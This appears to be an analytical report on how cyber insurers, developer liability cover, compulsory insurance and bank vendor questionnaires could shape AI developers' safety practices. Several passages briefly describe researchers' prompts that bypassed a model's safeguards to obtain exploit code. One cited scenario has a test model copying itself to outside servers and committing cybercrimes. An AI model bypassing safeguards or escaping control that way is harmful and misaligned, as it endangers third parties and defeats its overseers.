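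Insurers' usual checks work poorly for these questions. An external scan can show that a company uses Claude but not what for. Questionnaires can reveal more, but CyberCube expects even honest answers to be wrong or incomplete, and to go out of date quickly. It recommends frequent observation from inside the company, with the customer's consent.

On 1 September 2026 the broker Marsh and the cyber insurer Resilience launched a programme in Asia that relies on continuous external scanning. It needs no access to the customer's systems, which is part of its appeal.

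The insurer AXA XL and the security consultancy S-RM published advice the same month, and Hinton draws questions for underwriters from it. One is whether the customer can list its AI systems, the data each can reach and the actions each can take. AXA XL and S-RM also stress record-keeping. Investigators can reconstruct an ordinary break-in from computer logs, but after an AI failure they may need the prompts, the responses and a record of every tool the system used. Many companies do not keep these records.

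Such records help separate the model's mistakes from the vendor's, so they are one of the few things an insurer can require from a customer that might later provide evidence about a developer.

Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's were satisfied with how their policyholders managed AI risk, so underwriters may not feel much need for more evidence. But if CyberCube is right about scans and questionnaires, it is hard to see how the satisfied underwriters could tell whether policyholders were managing that risk well.

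### Prices fell while the warnings grew

Marsh publishes a quarterly index of commercial insurance prices. Cyber prices fell 7% worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 4 Percent in Q4 2025* (2026). CIR Magazine's *Commercial insurance rates fall 6% in Q2* reports a 4% fall in cyber prices in the second quarter of 2026. They fell another 4% in the third quarter, the 13th quarterly fall in a row. A Marsh broker quoted by S&P Global put the average reduction in Britain at 7% in the first quarter, and at 12% for mid-sized companies.

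In the United States, by contrast, Marsh's index shows cyber prices flat in the third quarter after a run of declines (Hemenway, 2026, *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*). *Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) reported in mid-September that US prices were still declining, but that loss ratios were rising and further cuts were harder to get.

Meanwhile Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorganChase, was giving increasingly serious warnings about Mythos, which his bank had been using since April. In October, Sellers (2026) observed in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* that the warnings had not yet affected cyber insurers' prices.

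Cyber insurance prices began falling in 2023, long before Mythos. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* attributes the decline to competition and to the large amount of money that insurers and reinsurers are willing to put at risk. Most insurers still made a profit on cyber policies despite the lower prices. An insurer that believed Dimon could not easily have raised its prices while its rivals charged less, so the falling prices don't show that insurers had looked into the danger and dismissed it.

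Falling prices weaken an insurer's power to set conditions in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a travel company can buy a cyber policy for $38,000 with no requirement to test its AI. A stricter insurer requires tests that cost the company $15,000 a year. If the company sees no other benefit in the tests, the stricter insurer has to offer its policy for $23,000 to compete. That discount makes sense for the insurer only if the tests reduce expected claims by at least $15,000.

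Insurers can keep cheap, familiar conditions much more easily than they can impose expensive new ones. That may be why S&P Global Ratings finds that insurers still enforce strong security requirements after three years of falling prices. Many companies already use controls such as multi-factor authentication, so keeping them costs little. Marsh also found that underwriters examined AI and dependence on vendors more closely in the third quarter. Answering extra questions also costs customers little, unless an insurer refuses to cover them because of their answers.

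Insurers would find it hardest to maintain a demand for proof of a developer's safety work, because a client such as a travel company can turn on a control itself but cannot make Anthropic run a test. If its insurer insisted on that proof, the company would look for another insurer, and in 2026 most companies had many to choose from.

This could change if losses rise. S&P Global Ratings thinks prices are more likely to rise gradually, but it also describes a scenario in which insurers underprice for another year or two, lose money and then tighten their standards sharply, as they did in 2021. It expects reinsurers to have the most influence over which happens, because they take on a large share of cyber risk. That would also put them in a good position to set the common minimum requirements that Trout and colleagues want.

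### When many customers depend on one model

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance per year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. The insurer expects ten claims a year, totaling $10 million. If the failures are unrelated, it will almost never see more than 20 claims in a year.

Now suppose all 1,000 companies use one model, and the only danger is a fault in it that has a 1% chance per year of hitting all of them. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. It therefore needs far more capital, or has to pay a reinsurer to take the risk, even though no single customer looks riskier than before.

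Leung and colleagues regard this concentration on a few models as the clearest new obstacle to insuring AI. They cite Kevin Kalinich of Aon, who told the *Financial Times* that insurers might absorb one customer's very large AI loss but cannot easily price an AI provider's mistake that affects many customers at once. An insurer can limit its losses from a hurricane by covering buildings in different regions. Spreading policies across industries gives less protection against a fault in a widely used model, because such a fault could produce claims in several industries at once, as Gallagher Re warns in a Reinsurance News report.

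Shared technology has already caused losses on this scale. In November 2025, an outage at a major technology provider cost an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion, according to *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026). Munich Re uses the outage as an example of the risk of relying on a few providers.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone the same day (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The government later lifted the controls, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July (Fortune, 2026).

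The losses were probably modest, because few companies can have built much on a model in three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. A similar order against a model that thousands of companies had relied on for a year would cause much larger losses.

Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 because of a legal order, not because the model had broken down. An insurer could have tested every one of their agents and still not predicted the withdrawal. A cyber policy might not pay for the resulting losses, because policies that cover interruptions at a supplier often require a cyber incident there, and a government order may not count as one.

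The order stemmed from tests by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner that also sells access to Anthropic's models. They found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the finding, reporting that every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

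Even so, Anthropic changed its product by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The company also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards for testing before release, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious such bypasses are.

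These are dated changes to frontier safety at the developer, and their cause is clear. A business partner supplied the evidence, but Anthropic acted after the government had cut off its sales. Anthropic does not mention insurers in its account.

Some customers wanted looser safeguards. Anthropic says many users had complained that Fable 5's safeguards blocked too much, and the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse, and admits that this policy has hurt it with customers. These measures make Fable 5 slightly worse for businesses that use it to write code, in order to prevent other people from using it to attack third parties.

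### Excluding failures of the underlying model

Trout and colleagues advise excluding losses from failures of the underlying model, which would solve the insurer's $1 billion problem. If courts upheld the exclusion, the insurer would owe nothing in the year the model failed and could price each customer's remaining risks separately. It would then have little reason to question the developer.

An insurer that keeps the risk has a reason to ask about the developer's safety, but having customers keep a second model ready is cheaper than getting the developer to improve. If the travel company's agent can switch from Claude to GPT within an hour, the insurer would probably lose much less from an outage at Anthropic, whatever Anthropic does about safety.

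Competition is discouraging some insurers from excluding risks. S&P Global Ratings reports that they are broadening their cover for business interruptions caused by cyber incidents at customers' suppliers, and warns that this increases the risk of many claims at once. Insurers can pass some of the risk to investors. In 2026 the reinsurer Hannover Re issued a $35 million bond that protects it against major cloud outages. That is far less than the estimated cost of the November 2025 outage, and the protection does not depend on any cloud company making its service more reliable.

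Excluding model failures would not protect insurers from the danger that Mythos raised in April. If a criminal bypasses a model's safeguards and uses the model to break into the travel company, the company's cyber policy would normally cover this as an ordinary cyberattack. Cyber insurers therefore have a direct financial interest in how well developers prevent misuse, and this is where their interests come closest to frontier safety. But they have little leverage over the developer. Refusing to cover the travel company would not put pressure on Anthropic, because the company may never have been an Anthropic customer.

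## Insurance for OpenAI and Anthropic themselves

An insurer that covers an AI developer can question it directly rather than through a vendor or customer. But the cover that developers have been able to buy seems too small to give insurers much reason to question them.

### What OpenAI could buy in 2025

In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had secured cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, with help from the broker Aon. According to Dey's summary for Reuters, that figure came from people familiar with the policy, but another person said the amount was significantly lower. All of them agreed that the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI might face. Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

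A $300 million policy would have paid a fifth of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the newspaper that insurers broadly lacked "enough capacity" for companies that provide models. Capacity is the amount of loss insurers are willing to cover, and they cover far more in other industries. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes policies in the low billions of dollars for airlines and nuclear operators, and some companies hold several. Trout, who wrote the paper, estimates that the commercial market could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, more than 60 times OpenAI's reported limit. Insurers probably have the money to offer developers more, but do not want to commit it to a risk they cannot price.

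OpenAI had considered self-insurance, which means setting aside investors' money to pay claims. It had also discussed a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. Large companies use captives for risks that outside insurers will not take at an acceptable price. The company pays premiums to the captive, which keeps the money separate and can buy reinsurance. Dey reports that Anthropic was already using some of its own funds to cover possible settlements.

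Neither arrangement adds much outside scrutiny. If OpenAI paid $300 million into a captive and then lost a lawsuit, both the premium and the payout would be OpenAI's own money. The captive's managers could ask to see safety tests, but they would work for the company whose cover they might have to refuse. A reinsurer that took on part of the risk would be freer to object. Self-insurance does avoid moral hazard, because the developer still bears the whole loss.

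The lawsuits behind these discussions were mostly about copyright. An insurer worried about copyright would ask where a developer got its training data, but wouldn't learn from the answers whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Dey mentions no safety conditions on OpenAI's policy.

### What Anthropic told investors in 2026

A company that offers shares to the public in the United States must describe the risks to investors in a document called an S-1. Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft on 1 June and published the full document on 26 October. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the document's list of risks included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI.

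In its IPO filing, Anthropic warned that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). Anthropic also warned that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

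Lawyers write such warnings broadly because investors find it harder to sue over a risk the company disclosed. The warnings therefore do not show that Anthropic asked for a particular amount of cover and failed to get it. Anthropic also disclosed that its insurance had not fully paid for the copyright settlement and that it had already given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

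The doubt about insurers' expertise matters more for safety than the doubt about their capacity, because an insurer that cannot judge a developer's tests has no basis for setting conditions, while one with little money can still set sensible conditions on a small policy. The head of cyber insurance at Liberty called Anthropic's warning "a signal" (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*). Insurers could respond to such a warning by asking developers harder questions or by excluding the risk.

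Anthropic also disclosed that its directors and officers insurance was becoming more expensive. This is not evidence that insurers had examined its models, because a share offering would raise the cost of this insurance even at a company that had nothing to do with AI. The insurers have a financial interest in whether Anthropic's public safety claims are true. If a safety failure contradicted what the company had told shareholders and its share price fell, shareholders might sue its managers, and the insurers could have to pay. But 2006 research by Tom Baker and Sean Griffith, cited by Trout, found that directors and officers insurers often fail to take steps that could meaningfully limit corporate wrongdoing.

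### Who pays when a model reaches outside computers

In 2026, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic reached computers outside the two companies, so this kind of incident was no longer hypothetical. In December 2025, Trout had described a much worse case as an example of a catastrophe that harms people who never bought the product. In his scenario, a model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

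In a milder, hypothetical case, a developer's model gets into a server at a parts supplier during an internal test. The supplier has no dealings with the developer. Nobody is hurt and no equipment breaks, but the supplier spends $2 million on investigators and repairs, then asks the developer to pay.

The developer probably holds three kinds of policy that might apply:

- **Commercial general liability.** The supplier suffered no injury or physical damage, and a generative AI exclusion might remove cover even if it had.
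- **Technology errors and omissions.** This is the usual policy for claims over faulty technology, such as an agent that gives a customer wrong information or writes a bug into its code. The supplier is not a customer, so cover would depend on whether the wording extends to strangers and to models that the developer has not yet sold.
- **Cyber.** Trout considers it unusual, but possible, for a cyber policy to pay when a developer's badly built agent opens a security hole or worsens a breach at another company.

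American courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, so the developer might win a dispute with its insurer. The insurer might argue that the break-in was deliberate and therefore not an accident. It would then have to explain whose intention it meant, because the developer's staff did not want the model to break in.

The supplier's cyber insurer might well pay first and could then try to recover the $2 million from the developer. Insurers rarely recover money from software makers, whose contracts disclaim liability to customers, but the supplier never signed a contract with the developer. A cyber insurer could therefore have a stronger legal claim against a developer whose model broke into a policyholder's computers than against one whose product the policyholder had bought.

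OpenAI's reported insurance would easily cover a $2 million claim, but other limits apply to larger incidents. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Policies also cap the payout for a single underlying mistake, however many people sue over it. If one faulty safeguard let a model into 50 companies' servers, the insurer could treat all 50 lawsuits as one claim.

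A developer with plenty of cash might pay the supplier without filing an insurance claim. Insurers would then have no record of the incident to use when they set conditions for other developers.

### Why a small limit gives the insurer little to gain

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer's models have a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. A precaution would cut that chance to 0.5%. Society's expected saving is:

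0.5% × $100 billion = $500 million a year

The precaution is worth having at any cost below that. Now suppose the developer's insurer has sold it a policy with a limit of $300 million. The insurer would lose $300 million in the disaster, so its expected saving is:

0.5% × $300 million = $1.5 million a year

If the insurer had to spend $2 million a year on engineers to check that the developer had taken the precaution, it would lose money by checking. It might still ask about the precaution in a questionnaire, which costs almost nothing.

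The other $498.5 million of the saving would go to whoever would have borne the rest of the loss. If courts would hold the developer liable for all of it, and the developer could pay, it would have nearly the full incentive to take the precaution even without its insurer. If victims could not prove that the model had caused their losses, they would bear those losses themselves, and they have no say in how the developer tests its models.

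A $300 million policy also gives the developer hardly any reason to take less care, because it covers only 0.3% of a $100 billion loss.

### When insurance reduces harm

Trout turns these two effects into a general test. He starts with the amount of care a company would take if it bore all the harm it caused and judged the risks correctly. Real companies usually take a different amount because of competition, limited assets or poor judgment. Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's monitoring, pricing and conditions increase care by more than moral hazard reduces it.

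Suppose a developer should spend $100 million a year on safety, but competition has pushed its spending down to $60 million. Once insured, it cuts spending further, to $50 million. Insurance makes the public safer only if the insurer's conditions then raise spending above $60 million. An increase to $80 million would be enough, but an increase to only $55 million would leave the public worse off than if the developer had stayed uninsured.

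Insurance can therefore help most where companies were taking too little care before they bought it. If the developer had already been spending the right amount, $100 million, the insurer could at best undo the harm caused by its own policy.

Besides using the usual deductibles, inspections and conditions, insurers can fund safety research or lobby for stricter laws. But insurers want to reduce their payouts, which they can do either by making accidents rarer or by helping customers avoid being blamed. Trout cites a 2015 study by Shauhin Talesh, which found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly coached them on how not to be sued. An AI developer's insurer could similarly advise it to write down less about its models' dangerous abilities, as lawyers sometimes do after a cyberattack.

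For this reason Trout prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for certain harms even if it was careful. An insurer then gains little by helping the developer look careful, and the surest way to reduce claims is to prevent the harm.

### What stops large developers from taking enough care

The textbook reason for compulsory insurance is that some companies are too poor to pay for the harm they could cause, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. Suppose a start-up with $2 billion in assets faces the same 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster. It can lose only $2 billion, so halving the risk is worth $10 million a year to it. If the law made it buy $20 billion of cover at a price that reflected the risk, halving the risk would cut its premium by about $100 million a year. A judgment-proof company has no reason to buy that cover voluntarily, because it would be paying to protect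 other people. Trout cites evidence from environmental law that compulsory insurance can improve such companies' behaviour, including a 2019 study by Judson Boomhower.

Trout concluded that this is not the main problem among leading AI developers, although he had earlier argued that it was. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and could have survived a $20 billion judgment. He thought the same judgment could bankrupt many start-ups, but was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might be able to raise the money from investors. He also doubted that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

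Anthropic's finances have changed greatly since Trout put its annualised revenue at about $2 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing by a writer on AI, reports that the company had $131 billion on hand by October 2026, enough to pay a $20 billion judgment six times over. This strengthens Trout's conclusion only up to a point, because Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so a $100 billion judgment could still ruin it.

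Trout gives more weight to competition for market share. Competition rewards developers for making their products more reliable, but preventing a rare catastrophe wins few customers and takes money and time they could use to compete. He cites press reports that developers had rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or run them after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on how to control future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers thought safety research should have a higher priority.

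This evidence is suggestive but thin. The press reports cover only a handful of cases, and the survey measures what researchers wanted, not what developers spent. Anthropic's S-1 supports the argument more directly. According to EconoTimes, it says that delaying or restricting a model for further tests could hurt the company's competitive position and customer relationships. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic will not slow down much unless the rest of the industry does too. Still, the race does not prevent every delay. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that by 30 November Anthropic had delayed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks on AI.

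An insurer that covered all the leading developers would not care which of them won, and it could require the same precaution of each so that none lost ground to the others. An insurer that covered only one would put that developer at a disadvantage by requiring the precaution.

Each developer also has a reason to leave the expense of safety research to the others. If Anthropic spends $100 million on a better way to detect a dangerous model, Google and OpenAI can read the results and copy the method. An insurer covering all three would benefit through fewer claims from each of them. Trout expects such an insurer to fund research on testing for dangerous capabilities and on controlling agents that nobody fully trusts. It would be less likely to pay for a wholly new way of building AI, which would not reduce claims from its customers' existing products.

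Developers also share a reputation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry, including operators that had done nothing wrong. Trout thinks an AI disaster could do the same to AI developers. The developer responsible would suffer only part of the damage to the industry, so developers would take too little care even if they were rich enough to pay their victims.

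The last major distortion is overconfidence. Investors in start-ups reward founders who take large gambles, and the developer that moves fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. Insurers are usually more cautious, and they lose money when they are too optimistic. But they have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from either, so their caution may lead them to refuse cover. Overconfident founders will not seek insurance anyway, which is one reason Trout thinks the law would have to require it.

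He also considers whether developers might take risks because they expect the government to rescue them. This is possible for an industry that governments regard as vital to national security, but he found little sign of such generosity after the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill in 2010. A government might also respond to an AI disaster with harsh new rules instead.

Trout does not try to measure any of these effects. His argument supports the view that developers have too little reason to prevent catastrophes, but it cannot show how far insurance would improve safety.

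### A compulsory policy and a shared insurer

The proposed remedy is a law that requires a few major developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Trout wants it to encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is an insurer that belongs to its policyholders. A developer could not meet the requirement through a pure captive. Smaller product failures would stay with the ordinary market, where he sees little need for government to intervene because insurers already offer cover. (His employer, AIUC, is one of the companies selling it, though it did not fund the paper.)

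A mutual, like a captive, is an insurer owned by the developer it covers, but the developer shares ownership with its rivals. If five developers had equal shares in a mutual and one of them caused a $20 billion loss, the other four would bear $16 billion of it. Each would therefore want to know how carefully the others were testing their models, and each would vote for the mutual's board. Agreeing on safety standards can create antitrust problems for competitors, but Trout thinks a mandate could protect them.

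Nuclear power is the main precedent. Before the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear plants had liability insurance from an ordinary insurer, American Nuclear Insurers. The insurer seems to have made a real effort to monitor the plants, but it did not prevent the accident. A 1975 law also required operators to share the largest losses, with payment due only after an accident, but this did not lead them to police one another.

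After the accident, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, collects good practices and grades each operator. They also founded a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which sells policies only to INPO members and charges premiums that depend partly on INPO's inspections. Trout calls the result an unusually effective case of self-regulation.

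Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40%, but a difference of that size would probably matter little to a leading AI developer. With the hypothetical 1% risk and a $20 billion limit, the expected loss is $200 million a year. If the premium were about the same, a 40% difference would be worth $80 million. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, based on EconoTimes's figure of $16.3 billion for the period. A precaution that delayed a major release by a week could easily cost more than a year's discount.

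The mutual's power to set conditions would matter more than its prices. With a $20 billion limit, halving the risk would save it $100 million a year, so it could afford a large team of inspectors. If the law required cover and the mutual had no competitors, a developer could not avoid an unwelcome condition by going uninsured or switching to a laxer insurer.

But a mutual's only real threat would be to refuse cover, which could stop a developer from operating. Four developers seem unlikely to use that threat against the fifth except in an extreme case, and if they did, the fifth would accuse them of trying to eliminate a competitor.

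The mutual would also have very few policyholders. If five developers each had a 1% chance per year of a $20 billion loss, the mutual would pay out an average of $1 billion a year. One disaster would use up 20 years of premiums at that level, and it could happen in the first year, so the mutual would need a lot of capital from its members or from reinsurers.

### Objections to compulsory insurance

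Insurers' ability to price a catastrophe that has never happened is disputed. Anthropic doubts that they have the expertise. Trout looked at how insurers have handled cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism, and concludes that they can generally price a danger they have identified, even with little data, but struggle with dangers nobody has thought of. He also argues that very large coverage limits make insurers investigate in advance, because they cannot afford to learn from claims.

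Insurance can reward safer developers even if its prices are wrong. Suppose the true yearly risk is 1% at one developer and 0.5% at another, and the insurer estimates 0.1% and 0.05%. It charges both a tenth of what it should, but the safer developer still pays half as much as the other. The insurer might run out of money after a disaster, which would be bad for the victims, but its prices would still have favoured the safer developer. For this to work, the insurer needs a reliable way to tell which developer is safer.

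A mandate would also give some companies a financial interest in how the law is written. Insurers would lobby to keep their guaranteed customers, and a mutual would lobby for its members, who would want a low cap on their liability. Trout himself has proposed a cap, together with a rule that victims of certain catastrophes could claim only from the developer. Both would make the risk easier to insure, but with a $20 billion cap, the victims or the government would bear $80 billion of a $100 billion disaster. For losses beyond what the market can cover, he suggests the government could act as the insurer and charge developers premiums based on their risk, which would work like a tax on that risk.

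Shared ownership can encourage secrecy as well as safety. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging evidence about both began to emerge. Other plant owners pressured the two companies, which abruptly settled. Those owners were protecting their shared reputation, and the same concern later led them to improve their plants. If an AI mutual's inspectors found a serious fault at one developer, the mutual might prefer to fix it quietly, even though outside users of the model needed to know.

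The most serious objection is that a mandate could displace regulation. Schwarcz and Wolff believe something like this happened with cyber insurance, when officials relied on insurers to gather data that the law should have required. A legislature that had just made developers buy insurance might feel it had dealt with AI safety.

The nuclear precedent supports the proposal only if regulation stays strong. INPO relies mostly on pressure from fellow operators, but a federal regulator backs that pressure with the power to revoke a plant's licence. INPO once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by passing damaging information to that regulator. Scholars whom Trout cites argue that operators maintained their standards partly because they feared stricter rules. Regulators also tightened their requirements after 1979, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement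 came from INPO and the mutual.

Nuclear plants are also easier to inspect than AI developers, because a reactor stays in one place and changes slowly. A developer may replace its leading model several times between annual policy renewals, and the most dangerous period may come during internal tests, before the insurer knows the model exists.

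## What banks and other large companies ask AI vendors

Most AI developers can manage without much insurance, but they need customers. Banks are among the customers most likely to ask hard questions, because regulators expect them to examine their suppliers. In 2023 American regulators told banks to identify, assess, monitor and control the risks that suppliers bring, including new kinds of risk. Judging by the documents that banks and their associations have published, banks' reviews of suppliers deal mainly with data protection and computer security.

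### How a bank decides what to ask

Financial companies share information about cyber threats through an association called FS-ISAC. Its *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024) accompanies a workbook of questions for AI vendors. People from Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Mastercard and American Express contributed, though not necessarily on behalf of their employers.

The bank first rates its plan from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk) in five areas: the intended use, how closely the AI ties into the business, the confidential data involved, the bank's ability to cope with a breakdown, and its potential exposure. The highest rating determines how many questions the vendor gets. For example, a bank that wants an agent to answer customers' questions about card payments might choose 2 in four areas and 3 for confidential data, because the agent can read account records. The vendor would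 then get the longest questionnaire, because the highest rating is 3.

For research or education, the bank asks only which underlying model the product uses and some basic questions about privacy, security and the vendor's own suppliers. For medium-risk uses, it adds questions about legal compliance, software vulnerabilities and model validation (how someone checked that the model works). For the riskiest uses, it adds mostly operational questions, covering data retention, logs, audits, technical integration and how the vendor manages changes. A bank can move or delete any of these questions.

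FS-ISAC leaves each bank to judge the answers in the completed workbook by its own rules, because banks differ in size and in how much risk they accept. The workbook does not give the vendor a score, and vendors have no common standard to meet, so one bank could sign with a vendor while another refused after receiving identical answers.

FS-ISAC returned to the subject a year later in *More Opportunity, Less Risk* (2025). Four of the paper's eight steps concern how a bank selects, traces, restricts and protects data. One covers test plans and another covers keeping up with weaknesses in models.

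### What JPMorgan tells its suppliers

JPMorgan, the largest American bank, published *An open letter to third-party suppliers* by its chief information security officer, Patrick Opet (2025). Opet wrote that fierce competition had led software companies to put new features ahead of security. He wanted them to treat security as at least as important as launching products, and to supply continuous evidence that their controls work instead of relying on annual compliance checks.

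Opet was writing about software that companies use over the internet, and he says AI makes the existing danger worse. In his example, an AI calendar assistant has access to a company's email, so an attacker who takes over the assistant can read confidential messages. He does not ask how suppliers train or test their models.

Opet's letter does not require JPMorgan's suppliers to document their training data, model development or fairness assessments, though some readers thought it did. *Infrastructure for Trust* (Buckley, 2025), an article for the British trade association techUK, reported that JPMorgan now required this. Such a requirement would have been an early example of a major bank demanding evidence about the models themselves.

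In December 2025, JPMorgan Chase revised its detailed rules for suppliers, the *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025). The listed revisions include wider encryption, a formal programme of penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) and an inventory of the components in each piece of software. None of them concerns AI models, and the rules on software development stayed as they were in 2024.

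In a one-page letter to AI suppliers, *Providers of AI systems carrying transparency obligations under national and supra-national laws* (Fox, 2026), JPMorgan asked them to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. It also asked that their products carry the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules, and be able to label or watermark AI-generated content, keep records and allow human oversight. The letter does not request any test results.

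Fox openly explains that new laws impose these duties and that JPMorgan needs its suppliers' help to meet its own. If a vendor adds a watermark after reading the letter, legislators deserve most of the credit. The bank may still get the vendor to act sooner, since a vendor might worry more about losing JPMorgan as a customer than about a regulator on another continent.

### Counting the questions

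The Cloud Security Alliance publishes a much longer list that any buyer can use. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) reports that the list now has 247 controls, or safeguards a company should have, and 320 questions about them. The Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) is a self-assessment where the company can justify its answers and supply evidence.

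Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* lists the titles of the 243 controls in an earlier version. Grouping its 18 areas by subject gives this count:

| Subject | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computer security, including access, encryption, logs and incidents | 130 | Strong authentication |
| Governance, audits, staff and suppliers | 52 | Background screening |
| Data protection and privacy | 24 | Data retention and deletion |
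| Continuity, change management and portability | 24 | Disaster response plan |
| Security of the model itself | 13 | Adversarial attack analysis |

More than half the controls are about computer security. Reliability has no area of its own, though a few titles relate to it, such as "Model Failure" and "Output Validation". The alliance built the list by extending an older one for cloud services, which is why it includes a control for clean desks. Another control covers automatic lock screens, but no title mentions weapons or catastrophic misuse.

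The titles give a rough idea of what the controls cover. "Guardrails" could include filters that stop a model from helping with weapons, and controls on human supervision and agents' boundaries are somewhat relevant to loss of control. But a company could answer questions about all of these without saying anything about a model's most dangerous abilities.

Banks rarely publish the questionnaires they send to vendors. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning organisation that also buys software, has published its own. The ACLU's *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025) has 53 questions, including 24 on training data, privacy and copyright, eight on bias and fairness, six on security and four on the environment. Only two directly address reliability, one on accuracy and one on invented facts. None mentions weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control.

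Some of the ACLU's questions are more probing than any in the bank documents. It asks whether each bias or safety evaluation led the company to change or withdraw the system. It also asks whether it could request further evaluations, and how long they would take. A full answer to the first question would give outsiders rare evidence of whether a developer's tests affect its decisions.

The ACLU and the banks both focus on harms they would be held responsible for. A biased tool would embarrass the ACLU because it is a civil liberties group, and a regulator can fine a bank for leaking customers' records.

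### Following one question to the developer

One of the ACLU's security questions is whether a system's generative AI features have undergone "red teaming, penetration testing, or adversarial testing." The bank could ask the vendor of its card-payments agent this question.

The word "or" lets the vendor truthfully tick "yes" after a single penetration test of the chat window. A better vendor would describe its attempts to trick the agent into revealing other people's accounts. The bank can check that answer by asking for the logs or repeating some of the attacks during a trial.

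The vendor also has to answer questions about the underlying model, which it did not train. It will probably attach the system card, a report that a developer publishes when it releases a model. The ACLU asks for this kind of document in a separate question. This part of the answer relies largely on the developer's own claims, because the developer chose most of the tests, ran them and decided which results to publish, although outside evaluators now examine some models too.

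If the agent ran on Claude Fable 5, for example, the vendor could quote Anthropic's figure that its classifier blocks 99% of attempts to use a bypass technique Amazon discovered. Anthropic measured how well its own fix worked, and the figure covers only that technique. To check the figure, the bank would need Amazon's prompts and a large number of attempts. In 100 attempts, it would expect one success if the classifier blocked 99% of attacks and three if it blocked 97%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

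An audit of the developer would help, but perhaps less than a buyer might expect. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommend an independent assessment at least once a year. The auditor picks a sample of models and confirms that each went through adversarial testing before release. When reviewing the safeguards on a model's inputs and outputs, the auditor also checks that the developer red-teams regularly, records the findings and uses them to improve the model.

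This would expose a developer that had never tested its models or had ignored the results, but the bank still would not know whether the results were good, because the alliance sets no minimum score for these safeguards. A model that resisted 60% of attacks and one that resisted 99.9% could both pass if their developers kept proper records and worked on the failures.

### What a contract can add

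A vendor answers a questionnaire before the sale and discloses only what it is willing to. A contract can require it to keep supplying information afterward and to pay when something goes wrong.

JPMorgan already requires suppliers to warn it before they make any change that materially affects its services. This could be useful with AI, because a developer can replace the model behind a product the bank has already tested. With enough warning, the bank could test the product again. However, the vendor first has to hear about the change from the developer and then decide whether it is material. The clause also does not let the bank keep the old model.

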